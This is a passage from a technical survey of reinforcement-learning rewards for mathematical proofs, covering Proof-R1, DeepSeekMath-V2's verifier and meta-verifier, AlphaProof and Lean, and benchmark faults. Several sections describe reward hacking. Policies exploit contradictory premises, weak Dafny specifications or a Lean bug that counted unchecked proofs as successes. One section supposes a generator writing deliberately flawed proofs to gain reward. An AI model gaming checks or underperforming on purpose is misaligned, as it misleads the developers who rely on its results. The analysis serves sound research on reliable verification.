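Zhang and colleagues trained and tested their models on ProverQA, a set of generated logic problems. The table compares Proof-R1 with PRoSFI and with GRPO, which here rewarded only the answer and the format. The last two columns are shares of individual steps, not of complete proofs. If each step independently had a 90% chance of passing, a five-step proof would pass in full only 59% of the time.

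| Model and problems | Training | Correct answers | Steps that follow logically | Steps that also apply the named rule correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, all | GRPO | 47.3% | 68.1% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all | PRoSFI | 59.6% | 62.6% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all | Proof-R1 | 62.8% | 70.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hard | GRPO | 23.5% | 48.9% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hard | Proof-R1 | 44.9% | 58.7% | 19.4% |
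| Qwen3-8B, hard | GRPO | 90.3% | 91.1% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, hard | Proof-R1 | 92.6% | 93.6% | 90.2% |

With Qwen2.5-7B, Proof-R1 is 15.5 percentage points more accurate than GRPO on the full set. PRoSFI, which gives a single reward for the whole solution, is 12.3 points more accurate than GRPO, so most of the gain doesn't require separate credit for each step. The comparison with PRoSFI is approximate because its code wasn't public and Zhang and colleagues had to rebuild it from its description.

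Separate credit matters more for the proofs, but how much depends on the measure. Before training, 67.6% of Qwen2.5-7B's steps followed logically and 18.9% also applied the named rule correctly. Proof-R1 raised the first figure by less than three points and more than doubled the second. Much of the improvement on the full set is therefore in naming rules correctly and building on accepted steps, rather than in drawing more valid conclusions. GRPO's reward gave no credit for either of these skills. On the hard problems, Proof-R1 has a clearer lead in logical validity, of about ten points.

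Removing either part of the method lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the hard problems, from 44.9% to 37.9% without the solver checks and to 41.4% without the dependency tracing. For the stronger Qwen3-8B, removing the solver checks hardly changed accuracy but cut the share of steps that applied their rule correctly from 90.2% to 57.7%.

### Premises in formal logic

The solver slows training only slightly. Each training step took about 3% longer with Proof-R1 than with GRPO. The solver also seems reliable. When the team rechecked more than 30,000 reasoning steps with another solver, the two agreed in every case where both gave a verdict.

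Preparing the problems takes the most work, because each premise and possible answer needs a logical formula as well as a sentence. ProverQA's generator supplies these formulas, but most problems outside such datasets don't have them. A developer would need people or another model to translate the text into formulas, and a solver can't check whether a formula means the same as the original sentence.

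If a mistranslation makes two premises contradict each other, they can't both be true, so the solver will accept any conclusion that cites them. A policy could learn to look for such pairs in other problems, as the policies in earlier sections learned what their checkers wrongly accepted. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fully checked proof establishes its answer, assuming that the formulas are faithful translations and the premises are consistent.

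They also tested the Qwen3-8B version on FOLIO, a set of human-written problems. Training raised the share of steps that applied their rule correctly from 38.9% to 59.7%, and raised accuracy from 88.9% to 90.9%, or three more correct answers out of 153. These problems also came with formulas, so the test shows some transfer to human-written problems but doesn't show transfer to problems given only in ordinary text.

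Proof-R1 also does not verify the free reasoning in ordinary language that the model writes before listing its steps, or assign that text any advantage. A proof that passes every check shows that the answer follows from the formulas, but the model may have reached the answer some other way and written the proof afterward.

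## DeepSeekMath-V2: a learned grader for written proofs

Proof-R1's solver can check a deduction only if every premise comes with a formula, but mathematicians write most proofs in ordinary language. An answer checker can't grade these proofs either. If a problem asks for a proof that exactly 18 two-digit numbers contain a 7, the answer is in the question, so every attempt can end with it. One attempt might count ten numbers with a 7 in the tens place and ten with a 7 in the units place, subtract two for overlap, and reach 18. But only nine have a 7 in the units place, and only 77 is in both groups, so the proof is wrong.

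DeepSeek instead trained a language model as the grader. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which a verifier learns to score written proofs, a generator (the policy) learns to write proofs that score well, and the new proofs become training data for a better verifier. The verifier needed its own training because models rewarded for final answers often accept proofs with obvious logical errors.

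### Training the verifier on expert scores

DeepSeek collected 17,503 problems from the contest pages of the website Art of Problem Solving, favoring olympiad problems that ask for proofs. An existing DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds, because its first drafts were short and error-prone. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a serious gap got 0.

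The verifier reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution. It writes an analysis of any flaws it finds and ends with a score s′. If the expert's score is s, the verifier's reward is

R = R_format · (1 − |s′ − s|)

R_format is 1 if the analysis follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. When the layout is correct, predicting 0.5 for a proof the expert scored 0 receives a reward of 0.5, and predicting 1 receives 0.

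This reward depends on the score but not on the reasons for it. Suppose an expert gives 0 to the flawed counting proof above. One verifier outputs the correct objection that only nine numbers have a 7 in the units place, and another outputs the false objection that 70 isn't a two-digit number. Both predict 0 and earn the full reward, so this reward doesn't train verifiers to find real flaws instead of inventing them, and a generator can't use invented flaws to repair a proof.

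DeepSeek's remedy was meta-verification, checking the verifier's criticisms. Experts graded a set of the verifier's analyses, again with 0, 0.5 or 1, and a second model learned to predict those grades. DeepSeek then multiplied the verifier's reward by the second model's grade, R_meta. The verifier now gets no reward for the objection about 70, even if its score is right. On held-out proofs, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier predicted the experts' scores as accurately as before.

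The rise is weaker evidence than it seems, because the meta-verifier that measured it had also supplied the reward. The meta-verifier's instructions are also to judge only the flaws that an analysis reports, and to treat an analysis that reports none as reasonable even if the proof contains obvious errors. The 0.96 is therefore evidence of fewer invented flaws, but it does not measure missed flaws, which only the expert's score can penalize.

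Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) later tested the idea with a stricter check in *AdvancedMathBench*. They trained a 35-billion-parameter verifier with GRPO on proofs from university mathematics. Their meta-verifier compared each of the verifier's analyses with an expert's account of the errors, so it could also penalize missed flaws. The verifier rejected 67.3% of invalid proofs when trained with rewards for the verdict alone, and 72.1% when its reasons were rewarded too, with no loss of accuracy on valid proofs. This improvement is consistent with DeepSeek's argument, but the test had only 94 proofs, so the difference is at most a handful of them.

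### A reward for admitting failure

The simplest reward for the generator would be the verifier's score for its proof. DeepSeek also wanted the generator to find and fix its own errors before answering. When asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response, the generator tended to call its proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. DeepSeek therefore gave the generator the verifier's grading rules and rewarded both parts of the response:

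R = R_format · (0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · R_meta)

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the generator gives its own proof, and R_meta is the grade for the generator's self-assessment. The table applies when the layout is right and the meta-verifier follows its instructions.

| Proof and self-assessment | s | s′ | R_meta | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed proof, real flaws admitted | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.24 |
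| Failed proof, claimed correct | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Minor errors, admitted | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Minor errors, claimed correct | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Correct proof, recognized as correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Correct proof, fatal flaw invented | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.76 |

A model that admits its proof is flawed gets a higher reward than one that falsely claims success, but a much lower reward than one that writes a correct proof. The best strategy is usually to keep repairing the proof until no flaws remain.

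The second term matters most on problems the generator can't solve. If all eight proofs in a group fail, their proof scores give GRPO no training signal, so the generator is trained only on self-assessment. If the self-assessments of two proofs acknowledge the flaws, those two get a reward of 0.24 and the others get 0. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so this gap has the same effect as one between 1 and 0.

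The formula may have a side effect on hard problems. If the generator can't tell whether a plausible proof is right and presents it as correct, its average reward equals the proof's chance of being right. If that chance is below 24%, the generator would get a higher reward by deliberately writing a flawed proof and accurately describing the flaw. DeepSeek doesn't report such behavior.

The self-assessment term may also be unnecessary. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that NVIDIA entered in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Its training used largely the same reward as DeepSeek's, but with a weight of 1 on the proof score and 0 on the self-assessment. The system still reached the gold-medal threshold. However, the paper doesn't compare this weighting with DeepSeek's, and the system used separate verification runs to check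 proofs.

### Labeling new proofs without people

As the generator improves, its errors get harder to find, and the verifier needs new examples that contain them. Expert labels become slower to obtain for the same reason. DeepSeek's replacement relies on the fact that confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one:

1. The verifier writes many independent analyses of a new proof.
2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports flaws several times. The analysis counts as valid if most of these checks confirm it.
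3. If enough valid analyses agree on the lowest score that any analysis gave, that score becomes the label.
4. If no analysis contains a confirmed flaw, the label is 1. In the remaining cases, DeepSeek discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

Suppose a single analysis has a 10% chance of finding a subtle error. The chance that 64 independent analyses all miss it is 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1%. But more analyses also produce more false alarms. If each analysis has a 5% chance of reporting a nonexistent flaw in a correct proof, about 96% of correct proofs will get at least one false objection in 64 attempts. The second step is meant to remove these false objections.

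In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labeling completely. DeepSeek reports that its quality checks found good agreement with experts, but gives no figure.

### Expert grades and the verifier's own grades

DeepSeek's results mix two kinds of grader and very different amounts of computing.

| Test | Method | Grader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | Heavy search | Experts | 5 of 6 problems solved |
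| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | Heavy search | Experts | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another |
| Putnam 2024 (undergraduate) | Heavy search | Experts | 118 of 120 points |
| 91 in-house problems | One attempt | DeepSeek's verifier | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| IMO 2024 shortlist | Up to seven revisions | DeepSeek's verifier | Scores rise with more revisions |

The expert-graded results are the stronger evidence. The best human score on that Putnam was 90. But these results come from a search that starts with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 analyses of each proof. In each round, the 64 best proofs are each paired with eight analyses, and the model writes a revision for each pair, up to 512 in total. The search stops after 16 rounds or when a proof passes all 64 analyses.

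The one-attempt comparison favors DeepSeek's model because the generator was trained to score well with this verifier and its rivals were not. *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of the model's strength because it used an outside grader, Gemini 3 Pro, to grade single attempts at the 60 problems of IMO-ProofBench. DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 57.9%, far ahead of the open model GPT-OSS-120B at 43.1% and about level with Gemini 3 Pro itself at 58.7%. So the generator is strong without search, though the grades came from Gemini and not from human experts.

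In the same experiments, Qu and colleagues ran their own model, which has only 4 billion parameters, with DeepSeek's search method, and its score on this test rose from 40.0% to 54.0%. The search used about 1.6 million tokens per problem, 17 times as many as a single attempt.

NVIDIA's result has the advantage of official grading by the IMO. Its system took part in IMO 2026, so it couldn't have memorized the solutions, and it used no formal provers or other tools. It scored 30 of 42 points, one above the gold cutoff, with full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two.

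### Whether the generator and verifier share blind spots

In DeepSeek's search, a single model writes and checks the proofs. During training, each generator also starts from the current verifier's weights. If the generator and verifier both accept the same flawed argument, the error will go undetected.

The reward can't correct the verifier's mistakes, because it measures honesty by agreement with the verifier. Suppose the verifier wrongly gives a flawed proof a score of 1. A generator that also calls the proof correct earns 1.00, while one that reports the flaw and scores itself 0 earns at most 0.76. If every analysis in automatic labeling also misses the flaw, the proof enters the next training set with a label of 1, which could make the error permanent. Majority-vote training has a similar problem when a popular wrong answer becomes the label.

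As evidence against this, DeepSeek reports that the proofs for its fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and that on the other problems the generator "typically identifies the genuine issues" in its proofs. Since experts graded the final proofs, this is evidence that the self-checking is useful. But "typically" allows exceptions, and DeepSeek doesn't say how many wrong proofs passed.

Repeated checks by the same verifier often make the same mistakes. Kong and colleagues' trained verifier missed 23% of invalid proofs in a single pass. If its mistakes were independent, the chance of missing a flaw in all eight passes would be 0.23⁸, or less than one in 100,000. But when they accepted a proof only if all eight passes did, 15% of invalid proofs still got through. The 0.1% in the labeling example is therefore far too optimistic for errors the verifier tends to overlook. *Evaluating Research-Level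 Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports the same pattern in ordinary model verifiers, which accepted the same invalid proofs in each of three runs on 21 proofs.

Checking proofs with a different model from the one that wrote them helps. *QED* (2026), a system for research problems, first used one model to write and check proofs in separate calls. The model often missed subtle flaws in its own proofs, so the developers made the verification stage more independent. Moshkov and colleagues measured the benefit on 300 difficult proofs, using three models from companies other than NVIDIA (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) to decide which proofs were correct. One of NVIDIA's models judged each proof eight times and accepted it only if all eight judgments were favorable. It accepted 4.5% of the incorrect proofs. Adding eight judgments from a differently trained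 version of the same model, and requiring all sixteen to be favorable, cut this to 1.1% but rejected 81.3% of the correct proofs. That rejection rate is tolerable in a search, where a rejected proof stays in the pool for revision, but it would remove most of the positive examples from a training set.

Even this panel unanimously accepted one proof that the jury scored 0, and a counterexample refutes the proof's conclusion. The jury also made mistakes. At the end of the competition, both the jury and NVIDIA's own verifier estimated the system's score at about 32 points, two more than the official graders gave. All of the excess came from the two problems with one point each, so models from four companies had scored the same proofs too high, although neither proof had passed the unanimous panel.

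Verifiers miss some flaws they are able to detect because of how they read the proof. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, found that verifiers often repeat a bad step and approve it, or silently supply a missing argument and grade the repaired proof. They searched for instructions to prevent this, such as telling the model to repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was substantial. GPT-OSS-120B found nearly all of 140 known errors with twelve prompts combined, and 108 with the strictest single prompt. The search had used the same 140 errors, so the combined result is optimistic for new proofs, but it suggests that varying the instructions works better than repeating one prompt.

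The objection is therefore sound, but on olympiad problems the damage seems limited when a system requires unanimity. The problem is more serious in training, where the generator can learn over thousands of updates to exploit what the verifier misses, as policies did with the judges of short answers.

### Proof verifiers in 2026

Most other groups can't pay experts to score thousands of proofs. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) labeled 20,904 examples for *ProofVerifier*, mainly by agreement among models. They kept a model-written proof only if five judgments from three models were unanimous, and people audited samples from each type of proof. In the audited types that they kept, the labels agreed with human judgment 94.3% of the time on average.

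Yang and colleagues then rewarded their verifiers only for the right verdict, and training was unstable. A guess is right about half the time, so bad analyses often earn a reward. Early in training, the verifiers also tended to accept proofs after a few lines, and GRPO's division by length reinforced these short acceptances until the analyses were nearly empty. Averaging over all tokens, as DAPO does, made the analyses longer and longer. They used a 60:40 mixture of the two weightings and had another model withhold the reward from garbled text. That model doesn't check whether the reported flaws exist, so a verifier can still earn the reward with a right verdict and invented flaws, a loophole that DeepSeek closed.

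On 238 proofs with human labels, their 32-billion-parameter verifier reached 82.4% accuracy, up from 72.5% before training. They also give a breakdown for the 8-billion-parameter version, which scored 76.8% overall but rejected only about 57% of the wrong proofs. A generator trained against it would often earn full reward for a wrong proof.

Labels can also come from machine-checked proofs. *LeanPRM* (2026) used Lean to label every step of 10,634 natural-language proofs, then trained verifiers that read such proofs directly. These verifiers beat ones trained on PRM800K's human labels on four of five benchmarks. Some of that lead may come from training on proofs rather than from the Lean labels, since PRM800K consists of solutions to problems with final answers. Using the verifiers to provide rewards has been proposed but not yet tried.

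Qu and colleagues trained a policy on a grader's scores and gave the grader more guidance. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem, and a 20-billion-parameter model used it to score proofs from 0 to 7. They first trained the 4-billion-parameter policy to imitate DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs, which raised its score on IMO-ProofBench from 20.4% to 39.5%. Reinforcement learning then added almost nothing on that test but raised the policy's score on another, ProofBench, from 33.3% to 44.9%. The gain on ProofBench is probably real, because the model that graded both tests was not the one used in training, and an experienced evaluator who read a sample of the proofs found no clear sign of reward hacking.

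General-purpose models are still unreliable graders. In Kong and colleagues' tests on 888 proofs, GPT-5.5 at its highest setting accepted 78.9% of the valid proofs and rejected 73.3% of the invalid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones. Across eleven models, skill at writing proofs correlated only weakly with overall skill at checking them (rank correlation 0.21). Better provers tended to reject more invalid proofs, but some also rejected valid proofs over trivial omissions.

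Assigning partial credit is harder still. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and compared models' grades with experts' on a scale from 0 to 7. They measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes larger differences more. Agreement between two experts was 0.76. No model reached 0.70 agreement with the expert grades, even when given a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without them, the best model reached 0.53. DeepSeek's verifier uses neither, although its three-level scale requires less precision.

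Research mathematics has no marking schemes, and the available tests are small. In *LemmaBench* (2026), experts reviewed 44 proofs of research-level lemmas that a model judge had accepted, and confirmed 67% to 83% of them, depending on which model wrote the proofs. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used 16 AI-written proofs from First Proof, a set of research problems, after dropping one especially error-prone system. Mathematicians had found errors in 13 of the 16. As of these tests, both from the first half of 2026, a model's approval of a written proof at this level could not yet replace a referee's. Stronger models have appeared since.

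## AlphaProof and Lean: rewards from a proof-checking program

A proof in ordinary language needs a grader, and every grader in the previous section accepted some wrong proofs. When a proof is written in Lean, a program checks every inference. Google DeepMind used the results of Lean's checks to train AlphaProof, which helped its team reach silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Rewards from Lean have almost no false positives, as long as the formal statement means what its author intended.

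### Tactics, goals and the kernel

This short Lean proof shows that if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor
  exact h.2
  exact h.1
```

The first line states the theorem. The symbol ∧ means "and", and h is the name of the assumption that p and q both hold. The next three lines are the proof. Each is a tactic, a command that works on a goal, which is a statement that still needs a proof.

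| Tactic | Goals that remain |
|---|---|
| (start) | q ∧ p |
| `constructor` | q, and separately p |
| `exact h.2` | p |
| `exact h.1` | none |

`constructor` splits the "and" into two goals, and each `exact` closes one with the matching half of h. Some tactics are complicated programs that may contain bugs, so Lean makes them build a complete proof in its basic logic, which a small program called the kernel then checks. A faulty tactic can fail, but the kernel rejects any invalid proof it builds, unless the kernel itself has a bug.

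### Proving as a sequence of decisions

In Lean, the state can be just the list of remaining goals instead of all the text so far. The action is a tactic, and Lean computes the transition by running it and returning either new goals or an error. Different tactics can lead to the same goals, as *LeanTree* (2025) illustrates, so a search can reuse what it learned about those goals. The theorem on outcome data in the Math-Shepherd section relied on such shared states.

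After `constructor`, a prover can also work on the goals q and p independently. The search tree therefore has two kinds of branching nodes: OR nodes, where the prover chooses among tactics and needs only one that works, and AND nodes, where it has several goals and must prove them all.

DeepMind released neither AlphaProof's data nor code that others can run, but in *NanoProof*, Kripner and Straka (2026) built an open prover whose search closely follows AlphaProof's. Its reward for a finished proof is −d, where d is the depth of the proof tree (the number of tactics on its longest branch). The proof above gets a reward of −2, because its two `exact` lines are on separate branches. A one-line version, `exact ⟨h.2, h.1⟩`, gets −1. *Reap* (2026), another search inspired by AlphaProof, also subtracts one for each tactic.

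A reward based only on the final result would give a short proof and a long one the same score of 1. With a penalty for each tactic, the value of a state estimates how many steps remain, so training favors tactics that bring the proof closer to completion.

### How AlphaProof learned

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) introduced AlphaProof, and the company published the method in *Nature* in November 2025. Few human-written proofs exist in Lean, so the team fine-tuned a Gemini model to translate about a million problems from natural language into formal statements. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove them.

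Because disproofs also earn rewards, a statement that becomes false when it is mistranslated can still be used for training. A mistranslation also does less harm than a wrong reference answer does in training with an answer checker, because Lean still checks proofs of the mistranslated statement correctly, even though it is a different problem from the original.

A neural network guides the search in two ways. It proposes tactics for the current state, and it estimates the state's value. The search repeats three phases, which Kripner and Straka describe for their version:

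1. It follows promising branches of the tree to a state that it hasn't yet explored.
2. It samples tactics there, runs them in Lean and discards those that cause errors.
3. It passes the new value estimates back up the tree.

Unlike a chess program, which has to commit to each move before its opponent replies, a prover can return to any earlier state. AlphaProof's search can therefore also sample new tactics at states it has already expanded.

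At an AND node, the search works first on the goal that looks hardest, because the longest branch determines the length of the whole proof. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) compares this to a mathematician who tackles the hardest part first. If a tactic produces two goals with estimated values of −2 and −9, the state before the tactic has a value of −10 along this route, and proving the easy goal does not change that value. If the hard goal turns out to be impossible, the search has done no work on the easy one.

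Each verified proof becomes training data for the network, which then guides the next search. This method is similar to the expert iteration that DeepMind used for grade-school word problems, but it uses Lean to check proofs instead of checking answers. AlphaProof trained this way on millions of problems over the weeks before the competition.

AlphaProof ran the same loop during the competition. It learns nothing from a problem it never proves, so it generated variations of each contest problem, trained on proofs of those, and continued until it could solve the original. A variation might be a special case that is easier to prove but uses some of the same ideas. Although this method trains on a single test problem, it can't reinforce a popular wrong answer as majority-vote training can, because Lean rejects incorrect proofs.

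### The 2024 result

AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at IMO 2024, two in algebra and one in number theory. Only five contestants solved one of these, the hardest problem in the competition. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one below the gold threshold.

Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours, but the systems took minutes for one problem and up to three days for the others. People translated the contest problems into Lean by hand, so the result doesn't test the automatic translation used in training.

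Newer systems have since surpassed that performance. *EUREKA* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a public proving service that runs DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model, without task-specific training. The model reasons in text, tries steps in Lean and revises its file until a checker accepts it. By November 2026, it had proved 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from an undergraduate competition, at an average price of $0.17 each. It also proved five of the six IMO 2026 problems, while systems built on closed models proved all six.

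Kripner and Straka's prover used less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computing, though it solved only 50.8% of MiniF2F, an older set of competition problems, with 16 attempts per problem. The best language-model provers solve nearly all of that set. Much of their skill may still come from Lean, since their developers could have included Lean proofs or rewards from Lean in the original training.

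### Rewarding each tactic

Most language-model provers that train with Lean get one reward for the whole proof. But Lean also reports where a failed proof goes wrong. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) turned these reports into a reward for every tactic. Unlike AlphaProof, their policy writes the complete proof without access to the remaining goals, so its state is the text of the proof so far.

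If Lean accepts the proof, every tactic scores 1. If not, tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the tactic with that error and all later ones score −0.1. Later tactics get the lower score even if Lean reports no error in them, because they build on a broken proof.

Kim and Yun then subtract the share of accepted proofs in the group from each tactic's score. They add the result to GRPO's usual advantage, but only at the tactic's first token. That token usually names the tactic, such as `apply` or `intro`, and so largely decides what follows. Applying the formula to groups of eight rollouts gives these advantages:

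| Token | Two of eight proofs accepted | None accepted |
|---|---|---|
| First token of a tactic, accepted proof | +2.48 | – |
| Other tokens, accepted proof | +1.73 | – |
| First token, failed proof, before the error | −0.88 | −0.05 |
| First token, failed proof, from the error on | −0.93 | −0.10 |
| Other tokens, failed proof | −0.58 | 0 |

In the mixed group, the method hardly distinguishes sound tactics from faulty ones. A sound tactic in a failed proof gets −0.88, which is worse than the −0.58 it would get from GRPO alone and only 0.05 better than a faulty tactic gets. The method mostly strengthens the reward or penalty for the whole proof at the points where the policy chooses a tactic. The distinction between sound and faulty tactics matters more when every proof fails. GRPO then provides no signal, while this method penalizes faulty tactics twice as much as sound ones, though it still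 doesn't indicate what to write instead.

Kim and Yun trained two models with 7 billion parameters on 10,000 examples. The table gives the share of problems for which at least one of 64 proofs passed. ProofNet contains undergraduate mathematics. Needing many samples matters less here than with ordinary solutions, because Lean identifies the valid proofs.

| Model and test | Before training | GRPO, whole proof only | With tactic rewards |
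|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean, MiniF2F | 56.7% | 57.9% | 59.2% |
| STP-Lean, ProofNet | 19.1% | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, MiniF2F | 57.2% | 57.4% | 57.8% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, ProofNet | 17.7% | 17.6% | 18.5% |

The largest gain, from 56.7% to 59.2%, amounts to about six of MiniF2F's 244 test problems, and ordinary GRPO produces about half of it. On ProofNet, STP-Lean rose from 17.2% to 18.6% with 32 samples but did not improve with 64. Lean has to check the proofs anyway, so the tactic rewards take almost no extra computation, and even a small gain may be worthwhile.

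Which tokens receive the reward seems to matter more than which of the two penalties is used. Spreading the reward over all of a tactic's tokens lowered STP-Lean's score from 59.2% to 57.8%. Giving every tactic in a failed proof the same penalty changed each of the four STP-Lean scores by at most one percentage point, and raised one of them.

Time limits on proof checking can also cause false negatives. Kim and Yun stopped Lean after 15 seconds, so a valid proof that took longer to check could count as a failure. In their experiments, a five-second limit gave the worst results, but limits of 10 and 15 seconds sometimes did better than 30, possibly because they favored short, direct proofs.

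### Valid tactics that make no progress

A tactic can be valid but useless. In the proof above, `rw [and_comm]` changes the goal from q ∧ p to p ∧ q, which is what h provides. Using it again changes the goal back, and Lean accepts it both times. In one of Kripner and Straka's runs, 18% of otherwise valid tactics led back to a goal that was already on the path. Their program removes these loops during the search. It also looks for unnecessary tactics in finished proofs, and could shorten 59% of those with more than one tactic.

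A valid tactic can make a proof impossible. Suppose the goal is "p or q" and only q is known to be true. The tactic `left` changes the goal to p. This is valid because proving p would prove "p or q", but nothing known supports p. The error appears only when a later tactic fails to prove p. Kim and Yun's method would give `left` the milder penalty and the later tactic the harsher one.

They interpret their scores as a rough estimate of the chance that the policy can still complete the proof. After `left`, that chance is zero, but a fixed score for valid tactics doesn't reflect this. AlphaProof's value estimates address this problem more directly because they predict how far a state is from a finished proof. But those estimates come from a neural network and can be wrong, whereas Lean reports errors reliably. Proof-R1's check for progress addressed part of the same problem in logic.

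### What the kernel does not check

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it cannot check whether that statement matches the original problem. Suppose someone translates the counting problem as "exactly 18 numbers below 100 contain a 7", forgetting to exclude one-digit numbers. The total is now 19 because 7 itself counts. Lean would reject every attempted proof that the total is 18, the correct answer to the original problem, and accept a valid proof that it is 19.

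Lean's conventions can also make a translation look right but mean something else. Subtraction of natural numbers can't go below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0. As with Proof-R1's solver, contradictory assumptions make any conclusion provable. At least one problem in an early version of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, had this fault.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five widely used Lean benchmarks for such faults. Automatic checkers produced 4,833 findings across 13 versions with about 10,000 problems in total. That figure isn't an error rate, because most findings are warnings, such as a possible division by zero, and the versions overlap, so the same fault can count several times. The stronger evidence is the 398 findings that came with a mechanical proof of the fault, such as a counterexample.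 More than half of those were in one benchmark, ProverBench, where the checkers flagged 199 uses of axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof.

These faults can lower or raise scores. The team chose 20 problems that were impossible to solve because of proven faults. Two provers solved none of them, but after corrections one solved three and the other solved two. Statements weaker than the original problem can raise scores. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) found mistakes in 118 of ProofNet's 371 Lean 4 translations, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that repairing the weakened ones lowered provers' scores. Small differences on ProofNet, like those in the table above, therefore deserve little weight unless the version is known.

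People are still needed to find mistranslations. On a test set of 92 problems, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the labeled errors, but only 24% of the errors it flagged were real. This is good enough for a first pass. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) used this kind of AI audit to compare formal versions of research theorems with the original papers.

### Exploiting the statement or the software around the kernel

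Verifiable rewards are more vulnerable to reward hacking than a survey cited by Gupta and Joshi suggests. The survey presents them as practically immune because a policy can't trick a compiler or a proof checker. But before version 4.20.0, a bug in Lean let the tactic `apply?` report success without a proof that had passed the kernel. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe at least three such "proofs" from DeepSeek-Prover-V2. The kernel hadn't approved them, but the surrounding software counted them as successes. A training program that used the same report would have rewarded them.

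Stricter software can close these gaps. Before EUREKA returns a proof, a separate program called Comparator confirms that the theorem's statement hasn't changed, rejects unfinished steps and nonstandard axioms, and rechecks the proof with the kernel. Comparator can't correct a statement that was wrong from the start.

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) shows how a weak specification can mislead training. The models wrote programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks that a program meets a formal specification. During GRPO training, the verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models had learned to exploit weak specifications instead of writing the intended programs. For example, if a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies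 it.

After removing the vulnerable tasks, Tan trained a model that could revise its work over several turns, and its verified pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. The two runs differ in tasks and method, so the gap between 58.1% and 31.1% doesn't measure how much of the first gain was false. The risk is probably greater for programs than for theorems, because a prover has to work with the statement it is given, while a policy that writes a program can choose any program the specification fails to rule out.

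Theorems can have the same weakness when the translated statement is too easy to prove. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount how Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, solved one of Paul Erdős's open problems in a weaker form than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistranslation until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

### Research proofs in late 2026

Lean now also checks AI-written proofs of new results. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a wide range of results from an internal model, some with Lean versions of the proofs. In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which said that any space equivalent to the four-dimensional sphere under continuous maps is also equivalent to it under smooth ones.

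GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a formal proof of the conjecture's negation that used only the standard axioms and had no unfinished steps. The conjecture is therefore false, provided that the formal definitions of terms such as "smooth" are the usual ones. Checking those definitions is much less work than checking the whole proof.

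The Lean proof doesn't certify the six papers that OpenAI released with it. The lead paper uses Khovanov homology to distinguish the new spaces from the ordinary sphere, while the Lean proof uses a count of objects called monopoles. The papers also contain broader results that the formal theorem doesn't cover, including that infinitely many such spheres exist. Mathematicians still had to check those results by reading the arguments, and specialists had only begun to do so on December 5.

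A checked proof doesn't show how the model learned to find it. Lean's kernel checks a proof the same way whether training rewarded Lean proofs, final answers or a grader's scores. DeepMind has published how it used Lean's results to train AlphaProof, but OpenAI attributes the December papers only to an unnamed internal model. Lean may also have helped after training, by exposing errors as the model worked. Ganguly and colleagues cite a 2026 study, *AlphaProof Nexus*, in which an elaborate agent solved nine open Erdős problems. A simple loop that wrote Lean proofs and checked them solved the same nine, although it cost more on the hardest ones.
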